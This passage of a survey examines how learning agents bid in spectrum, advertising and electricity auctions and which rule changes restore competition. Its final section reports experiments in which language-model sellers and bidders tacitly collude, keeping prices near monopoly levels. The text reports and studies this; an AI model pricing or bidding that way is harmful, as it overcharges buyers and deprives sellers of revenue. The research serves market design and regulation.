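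If both try to switch, they ask to drop four partial licences in total, but the auctioneer can accept only two drops before demand equals supply. Under one rule, which Canada used in its 3500 MHz auction, the auctioneer picks a bidder at random and processes its whole request first. That bidder gets the full licence, the other keeps three partial ones, and the auction ends. The alternative rule processes single licences in random order. Two times out of three, each bidder then drops one partial licence, neither has enough points for the full licence, so it goes unsold.

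The bidders' values come from a model based on Canada's 2014 auction. In the model, an operator needs a certain share of the spectrum and values anything beyond that much less, so a half-completed switch can be very costly. Each bidder knows its own values and knows that its rival's are one of up to seven equally likely sets.

The agents learned with one of two algorithms. The first was counterfactual regret minimization, which researchers have used to build strong poker programs. For each situation a bidder can face, it totals how much more each possible bid would have earned than the current strategy, and it makes bids with higher totals more often. d'Eon and colleagues used a version that samples the rival's bids instead of working through all of them. The second was PPO, the neural-network method that Deng and colleagues tested in pricing games.

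A strategy that works only if the rival never makes a mistake is unlikely to succeed in a real sale. To discourage such strategies, the rivals in the regret-minimization runs bid at random 1% of the time. All the agents also received a small penalty for bids that were less profitable at current prices, which broke ties between bids that would otherwise earn the same.

After training, the researchers had each agent always make its most likely bid in each situation, then searched exhaustively for better strategies. They added up what each bidder could gain by switching to its best strategy while its rival kept to the learned one. This total, called NashConv, is zero only in a Nash equilibrium. They ran both algorithms ten times on each of 50 games, made up of 25 sets of values under each of the two rules. Of the 1,000 runs, 904 had a NashConv of zero and 72 others were at most 0.1. They discarded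 the remaining 24.

Theory does not guarantee this result, because auctions are not zero-sum, so the result is good evidence that learning can find equilibria in small clock auctions. But the 904 runs did not find 904 different equilibria, since runs on the same game could end in the same one, and nobody knows how many the algorithms missed. d'Eon and colleagues recommend looking at the whole range of outcomes, because algorithms differ in how often they find an equilibrium. NashConv also measures each agent only against the rival it trained with, so a zero does not show how the agent would fare against one from another run.

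### What the rule change did

When each bidder had at least three possible sets of values, the agents under the single-licence rule learned never to switch at the same time. In many games this made the auction longer and raised revenue, but it lowered the total value the bidders got from the licences. When the bidders knew each other's values, they could avoid clashing under either rule, and the difference disappeared.

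Simulations with straightforward bidders led to the opposite conclusion. The auctions were equally long under both rules, and the whole-request rule produced more revenue and value because the single-licence rule often left a licence unsold. A government that relied on these simulations would have misjudged the rule change. Straightforward bidding was also not an equilibrium, with a NashConv between 0.18 and 3.10 in the games with seven possible sets of values.

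The learned result did not carry over to a larger game. With three bidders and a fifth partial licence, the whole-request rule led to longer auctions, higher revenue and more value. d'Eon and colleagues suggest that all three bidders can safely try to switch under this rule, which keeps them competing in the next round. The larger game also had different values and price steps of 20% instead of 5%, so the extra bidder may not fully explain the change.

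Checking the larger game was also harder. The exhaustive search finished for only 46 of the 100 regret-minimization runs, though none of those had a NashConv above 0.03. PPO mostly failed, and more than half of its checked runs had a NashConv above 10. Canada's 600 MHz auction, with ten bidders and 15 service areas, is far too large for exhaustive search. *Learning Best Response Policies in Dynamic Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a partial substitute, which is to train a new agent against fixed strategies, much as Xu and colleagues did with power plants. It carries the same risk of missing a better strategy.

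### Sealed bids for several units

Demand reduction can also occur in sealed-bid sales, because a bid for a second unit can raise the price of the first. Khezr and Taylor (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-Unit Auction design*, simulated six bidders that each wanted two units, with four, six or eight units for sale. Depending on the auction, winners paid their own bids (discriminatory), the next-highest bid from a rival (generalized second-price), or the highest losing bid (uniform-price). Each bidder used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and first trained for 100,000 auctions against rivals that bid at random. The bidder using PPO earned the most in every case.

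The ranking of the formats changed when all six bidders used PPO. The table shows average revenue per auction.

| Units for sale | Bidders | Discriminatory | Generalized second-price | Uniform-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Six algorithms | 17.39 | 17.21 | 16.79 |
| 4 | All PPO | 13.68 | 19.90 | 18.52 |
| 8 | Six algorithms | 14.01 | 8.31 | 6.43 |
| 8 | All PPO | 12.80 | 17.41 | 16.01 |

A seller that chose a format from the first kind of simulation could lose revenue if all its bidders turned out to be good learners. The PPO figures are not a reliable guide either, because Khezr and Taylor did not check whether any bidder could gain by deviating, and they judged learning by whether bids settled at a steady fraction of value. Their bidders also maximized a reward that divided profit by the item's value and included a small penalty for losing, rather than profit itself. *Learning in Repeated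 Multi-Unit Pay-As-Bid Auctions* (2023) reports lower revenue under uniform pricing than when winners pay their bids, which matches the mixed group's result. Its bidders' uniform-price bids also did not settle relative to one another.

### Simulations in which bidders do not learn

Other researchers give bidders a fixed rule and study the auction itself. The best-known case is the "incentive auction" of 2016–17, in which the FCC bought broadcast rights from television stations for $10.05 billion and sold 70 MHz of the freed spectrum to wireless companies for $19.8 billion. The buying side was a reverse clock auction, in which the FCC offered each station less and less money. A station that refused an offer left the auction for good and kept a place on the remaining channels.

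Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, in *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, simulated this auction with stations that accept any offer above their value. This assumption is easy to defend when an owner has one station and chooses only whether to sell, because the owner, like a bidder in a second-price auction, can do no better than decide by the station's true value. The assumption is weaker for owners of several stations, who can raise the price of one by keeping another out of the auction, and for stations that could also move to a less desirable band.

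Even without strategic bidding, some results depended on the assumed station values. The FCC had offered lower opening prices to stations with fewer viewers. This policy raised average costs by 5% under one model of station values, but dropping it raised them by 39% under another. Other findings depended less on these values, including that leaving out stations in the less desirable band would have raised costs by 20% to 30%.

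The auctioneer can also learn. Canada's 2014 auction took 108 rounds over 22 business days. In *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026) trained a neural network to choose prices that end an auction sooner. In a test with one item and two bidders, the bidders' values were 2 and 1, 4 and 3, or 6 and 5, with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%. An opening price of 5 gives the best chance of an immediate sale, but if nobody wants the item at that price, the auctioneer can't tell which of the other two cases applies. The network opened at about 3.5, where the number of interested bidders shows which of the three cases applies. This cut the average number of rounds from 1.85 to 1.65. The method assumes that bidders report their demand honestly, so companies that practised demand reduction would mislead it.

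### Language models and real sales

Researchers have begun to test language models as bidders, since they can bid without any training on auctions. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) has them choose whether to stay or leave at each price of a clock auction, but only one item is for sale, so they cannot reduce their demand. In one simulated spectrum market in *BLAST* (2026), second-price auctions among language-model agents reached 71% efficiency, compared with 75% among agents that followed fixed formulas. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to question bidders about which packages they want. Its best design reached nearly efficient outcomes with a fifth of the questions a classical method needed, but it reports a bidder's values and does not plan how to bid.

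No learned strategy is known to have bid in a real licence auction. d'Eon and colleagues did not expect companies to let programs bid unsupervised in such sales any time soon, because the stakes are enormous and the rivals' strategies unknown. Researchers at the telecom company Orange, including some of those behind the French and Italian examples, work on bidding strategies but report results only from simulations. Learned strategies are more likely to reach a sale through the playbooks that human bidders study. If rival companies bought their playbooks from the same consultant, they would arrive with the same expectations and might split the licences at low prices, as the four forecasters did.

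## Which rule changes restore competitive bidding

An auctioneer can choose what bidders learn after each sale, what they pay and which offers it accepts, but not what software they use. A regulator can also set conditions on that software. Whether a rule change helps depends on what kept prices from the competitive level. For example, a learning agent that never found out what a higher bid would earn calls for a different remedy from a power company that profits from withholding supply.

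### Telling bidders what would have won

The Q-learners that settled on low bids in the first-price auction knew only whether they had won, so after each auction they could update only their estimate for the bid they had made. Banchio and Skrzypacz also ran the auction with learners that saw the highest rival bid afterwards. These learners can work out what every possible bid would have earned. If the item is worth 1 and the rival bid 0.20, a bid of 0.25 would have earned 0.75, a bid of 0.30 would have earned 0.70, and a bid of 0.15 would have earned nothing. The learner uses these profits to update all 19 estimates at once with the usual Q-learning rule. In 500 simulations, bids rose close to the competitive level. They tended to stop at 0.90, where outbidding the rival by one more step would no longer increase profit.

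The term for later profits is the same for every bid, so it cancels out when the learner compares two of them. The learner in the earlier example values a bid of 0.20 at 40 and a bid of 0.25 at 37.5. If its rival keeps bidding 0.20, the gap between the two estimates moves 5% of the way towards 0.35, the difference in what the two bids would have earned, after each auction. After 41 auctions, the learner values the higher bid more. Without the extra information, the same change could take more than 750,000 auctions, because the learner rarely tries 0.25.

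Disclosure also keeps bids from settling back at a lower level. Two learners that have moved from 0.20 to 0.25 would normally drift back together, because their estimates for 0.20 still reflect the higher payoffs it used to earn. A learner that can see its rival's bid of 0.25 can work out that 0.20 would now lose, so its estimate for 0.20 drops below its estimate for 0.25. To return, both learners would have to try low bids at the same time, and when this happened in the simulations, bids soon rose again.

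Banchio and Skrzypacz point out that companies could use the same information to collude. A program that remembers recent bids can check whether its rival is keeping to an arrangement, such as taking turns to win. In a first-price auction, the bidder whose turn it is could bid 0.10 while the other bids 0.05. If either breaks the pattern, both return to competitive bids for good. With small bid steps, this is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.62. A program that sees thousands of similar auctions a day hardly discounts the next one, so it would easily meet this condition. The researchers did not simulate programs with memory, so their work doesn't show whether learners would find such a scheme.

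Other simulations weaken the case for disclosure. In Rawat's experiments, learners that updated their estimates for every possible bid raised slightly less revenue in first-price auctions than learners that updated only the estimate for their own bid. In the search auctions simulated by Decarolis and colleagues, better-informed programs paid less. The evidence for disclosure is strongest for auctions of one item with two bidders that experiment little.

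Before Google changed its payment rule in 2019, buyers on its exchange could choose whether to share and receive bid data, and Google announced that it would require all of them to do both. According to Google's help page *Bid data sharing*, both winning and losing bidders receive the data, and nobody can opt out in first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz see Google's choice as support for their result, but the support is weak because Google changed the payment rule at the same time, and either change could have affected revenue.

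### What happened to revenue after the switch

Some publishers saw display prices rise by 9% to 50% in the first days after Google's switch to first-price auctions, according to Digiday's *Publishers enjoy short-term CPM spikes up to 50% in first few days*. Such a rise is expected if bidders keep bidding as before. If two bidders value an item at 0.9 and 0.6 and bid those amounts, a second-price auction collects 0.6, while a first-price auction collects 0.9 until the winner learns to bid below its value.

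*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) compares publishers that had switched to first-price auctions with those that had not, using the fact that publishers switched at different times. According to the study's 2026 revision, the price of a sold impression jumped by 25% to 75% after a switch. The increase tended to fade after the later switches, although how far it faded depends on the statistical method. Goke and colleagues infer that bidders shaded too little at first and then learned to shade more.

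Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, studied a platform that changed the rule for all its auctions at once in early 2019. They used results from the same publisher's sites in countries that had not yet switched to predict what one large American website would have earned under the old rule. The website's revenue was clearly above the prediction in the second and third weeks, but the difference had disappeared after about five weeks.

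They then checked whether bidders really had learned to shade, by following bids for the same ad in the same place on the same page. These bids fell by only about 5% on average. To judge whether that was enough, Alcobendas and Zeithammer calculated how much an impression would have to be worth for the bid to make sense. If a bidder prefers a bid of *b* to a lower bid of *b*′, the impression must be worth at least

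[ *b* · *F*(*b*) − *b*′ · *F*(*b*′) ] / [ *F*(*b*) − *F*(*b*′) ]

where *F* is the chance of winning with each bid. Suppose a bidder offered $2.00 per thousand impressions before the switch and offers $1.90 now. It wins 55% of the time, and at $1.50 it would win 35%. Its current bid makes sense only if the impressions are worth at least $2.60. If they are worth $2.00, as its old bid suggests, bidding $1.50 would more than triple its profit.

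For the average ad in the study, the new bids implied a value at least 30% higher than before the switch. After three months, bidders were still shading too little on about three-quarters of the ads, with no sign of improvement. Prices must therefore have come down for some other reason, such as different bidding on new ads or by other companies. Alcobendas and Zeithammer looked only at long-running ads with many bids, so their result does not describe the whole market.

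They could not rule out that bidders were paying too little attention to these ads. The bidders may also have had a goal other than maximising profit. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that an autobidder that only has to meet a minimum return bids its full value in a first-price auction, so it would look here like a bidder that refuses to shade. The calculation also assumes that bids before the switch were truthful, but learning agents in second-price auctions often do not bid truthfully.

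Neither study shows the revenue collapse that simulations of low-bidding Q-learners would suggest. Bidders in these markets overpaid at first, but as far as the data show, their payments then returned to about their earlier level.

### When bidders want the best return

Some exchanges did report losses after switching, and Bichler and colleagues offer an explanation that needs no collusion: bidders that maximise return on investment bid very low in first-price auctions even in equilibrium. The loss to the seller depends on the number of bidders. For *N* bidders, where *N* is three or more, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a reserve price of *r*, Bichler and colleagues derive the equilibrium bid

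(*N* − 2) · *v*^(*N* − 1) / [ (*N* − 1) · *v*^(*N* − 2) − *r*^(*N* − 2) ].

With a reserve price close to zero, this comes to *v*(*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1), which is what a profit-maximiser would bid against one fewer rival. Three such bidders each bid about half their value, whereas profit-maximisers would bid two-thirds. The first-price auction therefore raises less revenue than the second-price auction, by a fraction of 1/(*N* − 1)², which is 25% with three bidders, about 6% with five and about 1% with ten. The loss is serious only when there are few bidders, but then even one bidder of this kind matters. In a two-bidder example where the rival maximises profit, switching from second-price to first-price rules cuts revenue by 30%.

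Returning to second-price auctions would restore competitive bidding among these bidders, because their best bid in that format is still their full value. Disclosure would not help, because they are already making their best bids under the current rules.

A higher reserve price also works, and it raises return-maximisers' bids more than profit-maximisers'. With two bidders, raising the reserve from 0.05 to 0.20 moves the bid of a profit-maximiser who values the item at 1 from 0.50 to only 0.52, but it moves the bid of a return-maximiser with the same value from 0.25 to 0.38. The lowest participating bidders must bid at least the reserve, and each bidder above them has to bid more to stay ahead. Average first-price revenue from return-maximisers rises from about 0.18 to 0.30, compared with 0.36 for a second-price auction with the same reserve. However, 4% of impressions go unsold because neither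 bidder values them at 0.20 or more. The Q-learners of Banchio and Skrzypacz responded much less, since a reserve of 0.20 mostly just cut off their lowest bids.

The field studies cannot confirm or reject this explanation. Prices that return to their old level are consistent with a market with many bidders, where every theory predicts a small gap.

### Limits on what power companies may ask

Disclosure does little to prevent withholding, because a company with market power gains from a high price however well it understands the alternatives. Electricity markets limit offers instead.

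*Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) simulated the UK market of 2018, with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. One company, or a group acting as one, used a neural network to choose its offers, and all the others offered at cost. When offers could go up to £600 per megawatt-hour, the average price stayed between £70 and £100 as long as the learner controlled less than about 35% of capacity. Above that share, it rose to between £170 and £220. With offers capped at £150, roughly twice the average price in 2018, the simulated average stayed between about £60 and £80 however much capacity the learner controlled.

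The largest learners mostly offered either the highest price allowed or zero. The high offers push up the market price when buyers need those plants, and the zero offers ensure that the company's other plants run and receive that price. A cap limits how far the high offers can raise the price. When Kell and colleagues varied the cap for the largest group, the average price rose sharply once the cap passed about £190.

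The simulation makes withholding look easier and simpler than it is. The network was rewarded for the average market price, not the company's profit, so it was not fully penalized for losing sales. The simulation also had no limits on power lines, and such limits raised prices most in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulations. Only one company or group learned, so the result does not show whether a cap would break up tacit collusion among several.

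A cap also cannot bring the price down to cost. In the earlier example, firm A raised the price from €20 to just under €60 by asking more for one of its two units. With a cap of €40, A would offer that unit at €40, still twice the competitive price, and earn €1,200 an hour, half of what it earned without the cap. If one of A's units broke down, only 90 megawatts would be on offer at €40 or less, and buyers would be 10 megawatts short while the rival's €60 capacity went unused.

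Real ceilings are much higher, both for this reason and because plants that run only a few hours a year depend on high prices in those hours. Under FERC's Order No. 831 (2016), American grid operators must verify the costs behind any offer above $1,000 per megawatt-hour, and no offer above $2,000 can set the price. This ceiling limits the damage in a shortage but does little to stop a company from doubling an ordinary price.

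### Cutting back individual offers

A more precise remedy is mitigation, in which the operator replaces a suspicious offer with an estimate of the plant's cost. Yu, Liu and Price (2010), in *Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method*, tested rules for California modelled on those of PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. The operator calculates the day's schedule twice, first with only the line limits that it considers competitive and then with all of them. If a plant has to produce more in the second schedule, buyers behind a congested line probably depend on it, so the operator cuts any offer above the plant's cost plus 10% to that level before setting prices.

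The simulation used a 225-node model of the western American grid, with demand data for May to October 2004. Each day, 23 large generators used Q-learning to choose a new markup of up to 16%. Without mitigation, buyers paid 9.7% more than they would have if everyone had offered at cost. Mitigation reduced this excess to 2%. It also reduced the excess cost of producing the power from 1.5% to 0.5%.

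Under mitigation, a high offer from a plant behind a congested line no longer earns more than a modest one, so the learner stops favouring it. The largest generator's profit was 47.9% above the benchmark without mitigation, but with it, strategic offers gained the generator nothing and sometimes lost it money. Two generators that together owned 64% of one area's capacity preferred markups of 12% and 8% on a high-demand day without mitigation, and 8% and 4% with it. Yu and colleagues call the two generators' behaviour implicit collusion. But companies with that much of an area's capacity may each gain from raising the price without the other's cooperation, and Yu and colleagues did not test for this.

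The numbers probably understate what learners could do without mitigation, because the 16% limit on markups was already tight and each learner had only 184 days to discover what was profitable.

The rule also has a gap, since it applies only to plants that must produce more because of line limits. Firm A, in a market without congestion, could still triple the price without triggering it. If the operator did apply the rule to A's second unit and cut its offer to €22, the price would fall from almost €60 to €22, and A's profit from nearly €2,400 an hour to €120.

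Yu and colleagues also tried giving some generators to companies that buy power for retail customers, each with peak demand of twice its own plant's output. Such a company loses from a high price because each extra dollar per megawatt-hour adds twice as much to its purchase costs as to its sales revenue. These learners offered power at close to cost when demand was high. But other generators' profits fell by only 1% to 1.5%, so changing ownership alone is a weak remedy.

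Battery offers are harder to mitigate because the operator has to estimate the profit a battery gives up by not selling later. California's grid operator calculates a battery's default offer by taking the larger of its expected charging cost (including losses and wear) and the price it could expect during its best selling hours, then adding 10%.

The limit fails if the operator's expected price already includes the effect of withholding. The battery owner could sell 100 MWh at €40, or hold back 25 MWh and sell the rest at €50. If the operator expects €40, the default offer is €44, and the owner can raise the price only to €44, by selling 90 MWh. If the operator forecasts from past evenings on which the owner held back, it expects €50 and allows offers up to €55, so the limit has no effect.

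### Auditing the program

Caps and mitigation restrict offers regardless of how a program chose them. Hartline and colleagues earlier proposed testing for collusion using only data from the program's normal operation. With such a test, a regulator would not need to read the code, find a message between companies or prove intent.

The test uses swap regret, which is like internal regret except that the bidder can replace all of its bids, each with a better one. Two Q-learners that share a first-price item at 0.20 both fail, because bidding 0.25 instead would have earned either of them nearly twice as much. Ordinary regret is too weak a test. Kolumbus and Nisan's two bidders, which always match each other's bids, have no ordinary regret, but either could earn about 0.53 per auction instead of 0.27 by raising all of its own bids by 0.01.

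Swap regret depends on the item's value to the bidder, which an auditor usually doesn't know. A bid of 0.20 against a rival's bid of 0.20 is sensible if the item is worth 0.30 or less, so a colluding bidder could defend itself by claiming a low value. Auditors can estimate a gas plant's costs but have no comparable way to value an advertising impression.

The audit also clears programs that keep prices away from the competitive level without colluding. Firm A passes because it has no better offer than the one that triples the price of power. The losing bidder in a second-price auction also passes. Its scattered bids leave the winner paying 0.27 instead of 0.50, but it would gain nothing by bidding more. This makes the audit useful to a competition authority that needs to separate collusion from other causes, but less useful to a seller that wants its revenue back.

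### Why a ban on implicit communication would backfire

Lawmakers have mostly looked at how programs communicate. Hartline and colleagues cite recent laws in California and New York and a bill in the US Senate, which they read as attempts to ban pricing algorithms or the exchange of information between them. That reading is broader than California's law, which concerns pricing algorithms that competitors share. Their 2026 result is a reason not to go further and require that programs' choices contain no useful information about one another.

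The proof starts with a player that has three possible actions and 1,000 rounds. In the first 500 rounds, action 1 earns 0.50, action 2 loses 1 and action 3 earns nothing. In the last 500, action 1 loses 1, action 2 earns 1 and action 3 earns nothing. The player does not know that the payoffs will change, and it aims to have no swap regret no matter when the game ends.

The learner has to play action 1 throughout the first half, which earns it 250. After the change, it can keep playing action 1 for at most 250 rounds. Beyond that, its total from action 1 would be negative, and it would regret not having played action 3 instead. It can't play action 3 in the second half because action 2 is better there. So it plays action 2 at least 250 times and finishes with at least 250, even though no single action would have earned more than zero over the whole game.

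The player does better than any fixed action because its choices have become correlated with the changing conditions. In the full proof, another learning program causes the change, and the two programs' choices become correlated without either sending a message. Hartline and colleagues show that, in some games, this happens to any program without swap regret when it faces a learner that adjusts gradually, as most standard algorithms do. A rule against such correlation would therefore ban programs for optimising well.

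The result supports auditing what programs earn instead of whether they communicate. A regulator can require low swap regret, because known algorithms achieve it. But the regulator can't judge programs against the Nash equilibrium price in every market, because in the same games their average behaviour stays a fixed distance from any Nash equilibrium. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that these are worst-case games. The equilibrium price is still a reasonable benchmark in single-item first-price auctions, where mean-based learners with equal values do reach equilibrium.

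A blanket ban on sharing information about competitors could reduce competition. Google's disclosure rule automatically gives every bidder information about competitors, in the form of the minimum winning bid, and in simulations this makes bidders compete. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators look harder at suppliers that serve several competitors and at services that pool sensitive data, and that they protect companies whose programs pass a statistical test.

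### What the law requires of power traders

REMIT, the EU regulation on the integrity of wholesale energy markets, already places duties on automated traders. Under Article 5a, added in 2024, a company counts as an algorithmic trader if its software sets the price, timing or quantity of orders with little or no human involvement. The company must notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. It must also test and monitor its systems, set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. The regulator can demand a description of the trading strategy and its limits.

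These duties deal mainly with software that malfunctions or disrupts the market. A learning program could meet all of them and still withhold. REMIT's separate ban on market manipulation comes closer to addressing withholding, because it covers orders that hold a price at an artificial level, whether a person or a program places them.

The main federal rules for American power markets apply to sellers whatever software they use. FERC's rule against manipulation (18 CFR 1c.2) prohibits fraud in connection with power sales, and FERC must show that the seller acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It would be hard to apply that rule to a program that learned by itself that withholding is profitable, if nobody lied or meant it to happen. Sellers must also follow each market's approved rules and give its operator accurate information (18 CFR 35.41). Most US protection against learned withholding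 therefore comes from mitigation, which works regardless of the seller's intent.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Neither disclosure nor an audit would stop bids from cycling. The learners that Kolumbus and Nisan simulated in the two-slot auction already had data on what every bid would have earned, and their bids cycled because the losing bidder still gets half the clicks.

The payment rule matters more, but the right choice depends on the bidders. Charging winners the next-highest bid removes profit-seeking advertisers' reason for repeated bid cutting, which caused the sawtooth pattern at Overture. When autobidders must meet a minimum return, the same rule allows bids to cycle or become chaotic, and charging winners their own bids prevents this. A platform that supplies the autobidders can also make them react less strongly to each result, but this does not help in markets like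 the three-bidder ring, where bids cycle even when they change smoothly.

| Failure | Rule change | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low first-price bids from learners that rarely try alternatives | Disclose the lowest winning bid | May help programs with memory to collude; may lower revenue when several slots are for sale |
| Low first-price bids from bidders that maximise return on investment | Second-price rule or a higher reserve price | Second-price learners may also underbid; a reserve leaves some items unsold |
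| Tacit collusion | Audit of swap regret | The auditor has to know values or costs |
| Withholding behind a congested line | Mitigation to cost plus a margin | Hard to apply to batteries; misses withholding elsewhere |
| Withholding without congestion | Price cap or more owners | A low cap can cause shortages; a high one rarely matters |
| Cycles among profit-seeking bidders for several slots | Charge the next-highest bid | Learners may pay less than truthful bidders would |
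| Cycles among autobidders with a minimum return | Charge winners their own bids | Works only if each program scales all its bids by one multiplier |

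## What the results imply for wider markets of AI agents

Each of these rule changes works only inside an auction. In a wider market, programs may also pay one another directly, negotiate over goods that no auctioneer has defined, and run on language models that nobody trained to bid.

### Paying rivals to bid zero

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo value an item at $10, $6 and $4, and a no-regret program bids for each of them in repeated second-price auctions. If the programs bid truthfully, Ada wins, pays $6 and earns $4. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) shows how she can earn much more. Her program pays each rival's program 10 cents after every auction in which that rival bids zero. If her program bids anything other than $10, it must also pay each rival $40.

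The $40 penalty makes $10 the best bid for Ada's program in every case. Without the penalty, her program might drift down to $3, because any positive bid wins for free when her rivals bid zero. Ben's program would then learn that it could win at a profit. When Ada's program bids $10, Ben and Cleo can win only by paying $10 for something worth less to them. A losing bid above zero earns them nothing, while a bid of zero earns 10 cents, so their programs learn to bid zero. Ada then wins every auction, paying the seller nothing and her rivals a total of 20 cents. She earns $9.80 instead of $4, and the seller's revenue falls from $6 to zero.

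Ben can't profitably counter this scheme with payments of his own. To make a bid below $10 worthwhile for Ada's program, he would have to cover at least $70 of its $80 penalty. He would get $40 back as his share of the penalty and at most $6 from the item, so he would lose at least $24. Ada can gain no more than another 20 cents, because the item is worth only $10 to her. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that such an arrangement exists for any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ. They call an auction stable if no bidder gains by introducing payments, and show that the second-price auction is not stable, whichever no-regret learners the bidders use.

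The theorem describes the long run, and reaching it could be expensive. If Ada's program tried other bids 100 times while learning, the penalties would cost her $8,000, and she would need about 1,400 auctions to earn that back.

Payments also reduce revenue in first-price auctions. Suppose two mean-based learners have values of $1 and $0.50. Without payments, the higher-value bidder wins at about $0.50 and its rival earns nothing. The higher-value bidder earns the most by paying its rival $0.25 for each bid of zero. The rival then bids zero three-quarters of the time, and the higher-value bidder can bid zero half the time. The higher-value bidder earns about $0.56 per auction, its rival earns $0.25, and the seller's revenue drops to about $0.10. The rival wins about 18% of auctions, so some items go to the bidder who values them less. In simulations of 100,000 auctions, the learners' bids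 matched these predictions closely.

Both results assume that values stay fixed and that each bidder commits to a payment rule long enough for the programs to learn. On an advertising exchange, where the highest-value bidder changes from one impression to the next, Ada would not know when to pay. A reserve price would also limit the damage, since Ada would still have to pay at least that much. But the incentive to pay rivals extends beyond this particular scheme. The law treats side payments between human bidders as collusion, but Kolumbus and colleagues point out that the legal boundaries for programs are still unclear.

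Outside auctions, such payments can be useful. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both learners defect and earn 1/3 each. If one pays the other slightly more than 1/3 to cooperate, their joint payoff rises from 2/3 to 2. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that payments never leave either player worse off in a two-player game. In an auction, the bidders' gain comes out of the seller's revenue.

### Language models as sellers and bidders

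A language model can set prices or bid without any training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Before each round, each copy read up to 100 rounds of price history, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. The model never changed, so it could learn only from this text. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

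Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. When the instructions included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", the sellers' profits came close to the monopoly level. When they included a reminder that a lower price than the rival's usually sells more, the average price was 1.69. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners took thousands of times as long as these sellers to settle at high prices.

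The models' notes helped keep prices up. Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of completed runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the next step. The models then set substantially higher prices. In February 2026 they repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

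They also tested GPT-4 in the two-bidder first-price auction that Banchio and Skrzypacz had studied. After each auction, the bidders learned the lowest bid that would have won, which is the information that made Q-learners bid close to the competitive level. When the prompt reminded the model that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, leaving the seller about 77%. When the prompt instead reminded it that higher bids win more often, the seller got about 99%. Sellers therefore can't rely on disclosing winning bids to make language models compete, because one sentence in a bidder's private instructions may matter more. The evidence is thin, though, with 12 runs per prompt in early 2024, and the GPT-5.2 test did not include auctions.

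The way a company connects the model to the market also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where the cheaper seller gets all the buyers. Models that chose one price every round, after reading the full history including the rival's prices, kept prices high against copies of themselves. Because calling a model for every sale is expensive, the researchers also had models choose the probability of charging each price every 25 rounds, based on a summary of past results. These models moved towards the competitive price against copies of themselves.

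When Bichler and colleagues paired models with different set-ups, in some pairs one model kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices could stay above cost. The language models earned more than learners such as Exp3 by adapting faster, but this advantage largely disappeared against learners that could work out what every price would have earned. Regulators who examine only a company's model and its prompt would miss much of what determines its prices.

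### What happens when the agents differ

In real markets, competing companies will probably not use identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much differences between agents matter, using a 32-billion-parameter open model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and counted prices as settled once they stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. They set a discount factor in each seller's prompt, using 0.95 to make the seller patient and 0 to make it short-sighted.

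Two patient sellers settled in all ten runs, after an average of 195 rounds and at an average price of $1.80. The table shows the results for other markets, where all sellers were patient unless noted otherwise.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | $1.47 | 10% |
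| One sees the rival's past prices, one does not | $1.58 | $1.47 | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | $1.47 | 8% |
| 32-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models | $1.78 | $1.47 | 21% |
| Three | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| Four | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| Five | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

With five sellers, even the lowest price in the final round, which is the one the table gives, was about 15% above the competitive price, which is about $1.31 under the same demand formula. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which makes the gap only 3%. Buyers did worse with three sellers than with two, since the price was $2.00, exactly what a monopolist selling all three products would charge.

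A simple model explains why hiding prices should weaken collusion. Suppose a seller can charge either the monopoly price or the competitive price, and a cut that its rival notices brings competitive prices for good. In this market, cutting the price earns 0.030 more in the first round and costs 0.115 in every later round if the rival notices. Holding the price up is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least

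0.030 / (0.030 + 0.115 ρ),

where ρ is the chance that the rival notices. That is about 0.21 if the rival always notices and about 0.51 if it notices one cut in four. If the rival never notices, no amount of patience is enough.

Stating a time preference in the prompt doesn't always have the expected effect. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price hardly changed, and the models mentioned price wars more often. That instruction was much milder than a discount factor of zero.

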